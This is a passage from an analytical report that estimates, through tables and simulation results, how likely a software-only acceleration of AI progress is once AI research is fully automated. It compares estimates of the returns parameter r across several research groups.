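chance that r is above 1 = ln(3m) / ln 9

Davidson and Houlden publish only the result for a median of 1.2. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to different ways of accounting for fixed compute. All of them include the reduction for returns that worsen by 2030.

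| Treatment of fixed compute | Median r | Chance of acceleration at first |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 2.8 | 97% |
| Cut for experiment compute that stops growing | 2.1 | 84% |
| Cut for a fixed scale of hardware | 1.6 | 71% |
| Both cuts, as in August | 1.2 | 58% |
| Correction for past compute growth, with α at one half | 0.7 | 34% |
| Language-model estimate, with α at one third and efficiency growing threefold a year | 0.5 | 18% |

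The two compute cuts lower the chance of acceleration from near certainty to slightly better than even. With the correction derived from the August equation, a fizzle is twice as likely as an explosion. The choice between these corrections affects the result more than any later step in the simulation.

The width of the range matters much less when the median is close to 1. At a median of 1.2, the chance would be 54% if r could be higher or lower by a factor of ten instead of three, and 63% if the factor were only two. A figure near 60% therefore mostly reflects a median slightly above 1 and a lot of uncertainty.

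The extreme values are less reliable. For example, with a median of 0.3, the formula gives a zero chance of acceleration only because the range is cut off at 0.9.

### Adding a ceiling on speed

When ρ is below 0, r falls as labour outgrows compute, so progress that accelerates at first may soon stop accelerating. For progress still to be accelerating after labour has grown by a factor of L, r must start above (1 + L^|ρ|)/2. For a 1,000-fold increase in labour, r must start above 1.5 at ρ = −0.1, 2.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 8.4 at ρ = −0.4. The simulation never draws an r above 3.6, so it never reaches the last of these thresholds.

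The next table gives the share of the August range for r that meets this condition. It leaves out the effective limits.

| ρ | Still accelerating after labour grows 10-fold | After 1,000-fold | After 17-million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| −0.1 | 53% | 40% | 6% |
| −0.2 | 47% | 17% | 0% |
| −0.4 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The last column corresponds to three years of AI progress, or 24 doublings of software. A 1,000-fold increase is only about 10 doublings, or a year and a quarter of progress.

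If every value of ρ in Davidson's preferred range, from −0.2 to 0, is equally likely, the chance that progress is still accelerating after a 1,000-fold increase is 39%. Effective limits lower the figures further. If those limits are 88 doublings away, the middle column becomes 53%, 34%, 11% and 0%.

All of this assumes that labour equals 1 on ASARA's first day. If labour instead equals 1 today, the percentages in the middle column apply almost from the start, because ASARA increases labour 900-fold.

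### How much a fizzle could still achieve

Even a fizzle can start very fast. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with a year's improvement in leading AI systems today. In the August units, it would be closer to seven months' improvement.

The August rule allows more. The table shows how many years of AI progress would occur in the first year after ASARA, assuming p is 0.3 and the limits are 88 doublings away.

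| r at the start | Initial speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | about 10 | about 10 |

A fizzle that starts fast can therefore produce as much progress in a year as an explosion that starts at a moderate speed. For example, an r of 0.9 with an initial speed-up of 32 yields about as much as an r of 1.2 with an initial speed-up of 8. Roughly one in ten simulated runs with r below 1 should still achieve three years of progress in one year.

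A large explosion can also start slowly. With an r of 2.1 and a speed-up of 2, the first year brings less than two years of progress, but the second brings about seven.

A ceiling on speed reduces these amounts, and the reduction depends heavily on when labour equals 1. In the next table, λ is 0.6, β starts at 0.25, and the limits are again 88 doublings away. The initial speed-up is 8 throughout the first column of results. In the second column, the shortage of compute also lowers the initial speed-up, to between 7.7 at ρ = 0 and 2.6 at ρ = −0.4.

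| ρ | Years of progress in the first year, labour set to 1 when ASARA arrives | Labour set to 1 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| −0.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| −0.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| −0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

In the lower right corner, AI research is fully automated and AI still progresses more slowly than it does now. Software would improve faster than it does today, since it currently contributes only half a year of progress per year, but not fast enough to replace the contribution of new chips. This is what the sceptical case implies if AI research resembles manufacturing. At ρ = −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, fully automated research would at best match today's overall pace.

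All of these figures are calculated with the other inputs at their medians. The simulation draws its inputs independently. If it didn't, more runs would combine a slow start with a fizzle, and more would combine a fast start with an explosion.

### Estimates from outside the three documents

Greenblatt estimates a roughly 50% chance that a software-only explosion is feasible. By this he means a gain of more than 500-fold in effective compute above the existing trend, or about five years of progress in algorithms, with no deadline. Software accounts for half of AI progress in the August model, so this gain equals about two and a half years of AI progress. The closest figure from that model is a 57% chance of three years of AI progress in one year, so the two views are similar.

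He acknowledged an error in his supporting calculation. A commenter's correction gave a ratio equivalent to an r of 0.9 if software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and just under 1 if it grows fourfold. Greenblatt then added that a gain in training efficiency may raise AI labour by nearly the square of that gain, which would roughly double the ratio. With the August spread, a median r of 0.9 gives a 45% chance of acceleration, and a median of 1.8 gives 77%.

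Davidson and Houlden also compare their model with the AI 2027 scenario. They estimate that the scenario's median forecast amounts to about ten years of AI progress in 13 months, and their model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

The closest thing to a 2026 update of the March report is a paper by the same researchers with Chan and colleagues. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

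Chan and colleagues treat compute as a separate obstacle and call the evidence on it mixed. With the August spread, their central estimates would imply a 58% to 79% chance of acceleration. Applying both August compute cuts would lower that to between 19% and 40%. They don't give a probability of their own in the main text, and they say more data is needed to settle how much compute the experiments require.

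Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for ρ by asking whether today's feedback loop is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow ever faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They multiply three responses: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

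Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their calibration, progress accelerates only if each point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop is therefore at roughly 60% of the strength needed for acceleration, though they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

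That 60% is neither a probability nor an estimate of r after full automation. People still do much of the research, so further automation could strengthen the loop considerably, while a shortage of experiment compute could weaken it. In an informal METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors explain that they study the loop to learn whether AI capabilities will start to grow faster than they have over the past five years. For that purpose, a threshold that researchers can check every few months is more useful than a single forecast.

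Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI might accelerate only at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising algorithms, and improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data. Software could then pass r = 1 and double many times in quick succession without producing the broad gains that people associate with three or ten years of AI progress. The August simulation can't represent this possibility because it treats capability as one number.
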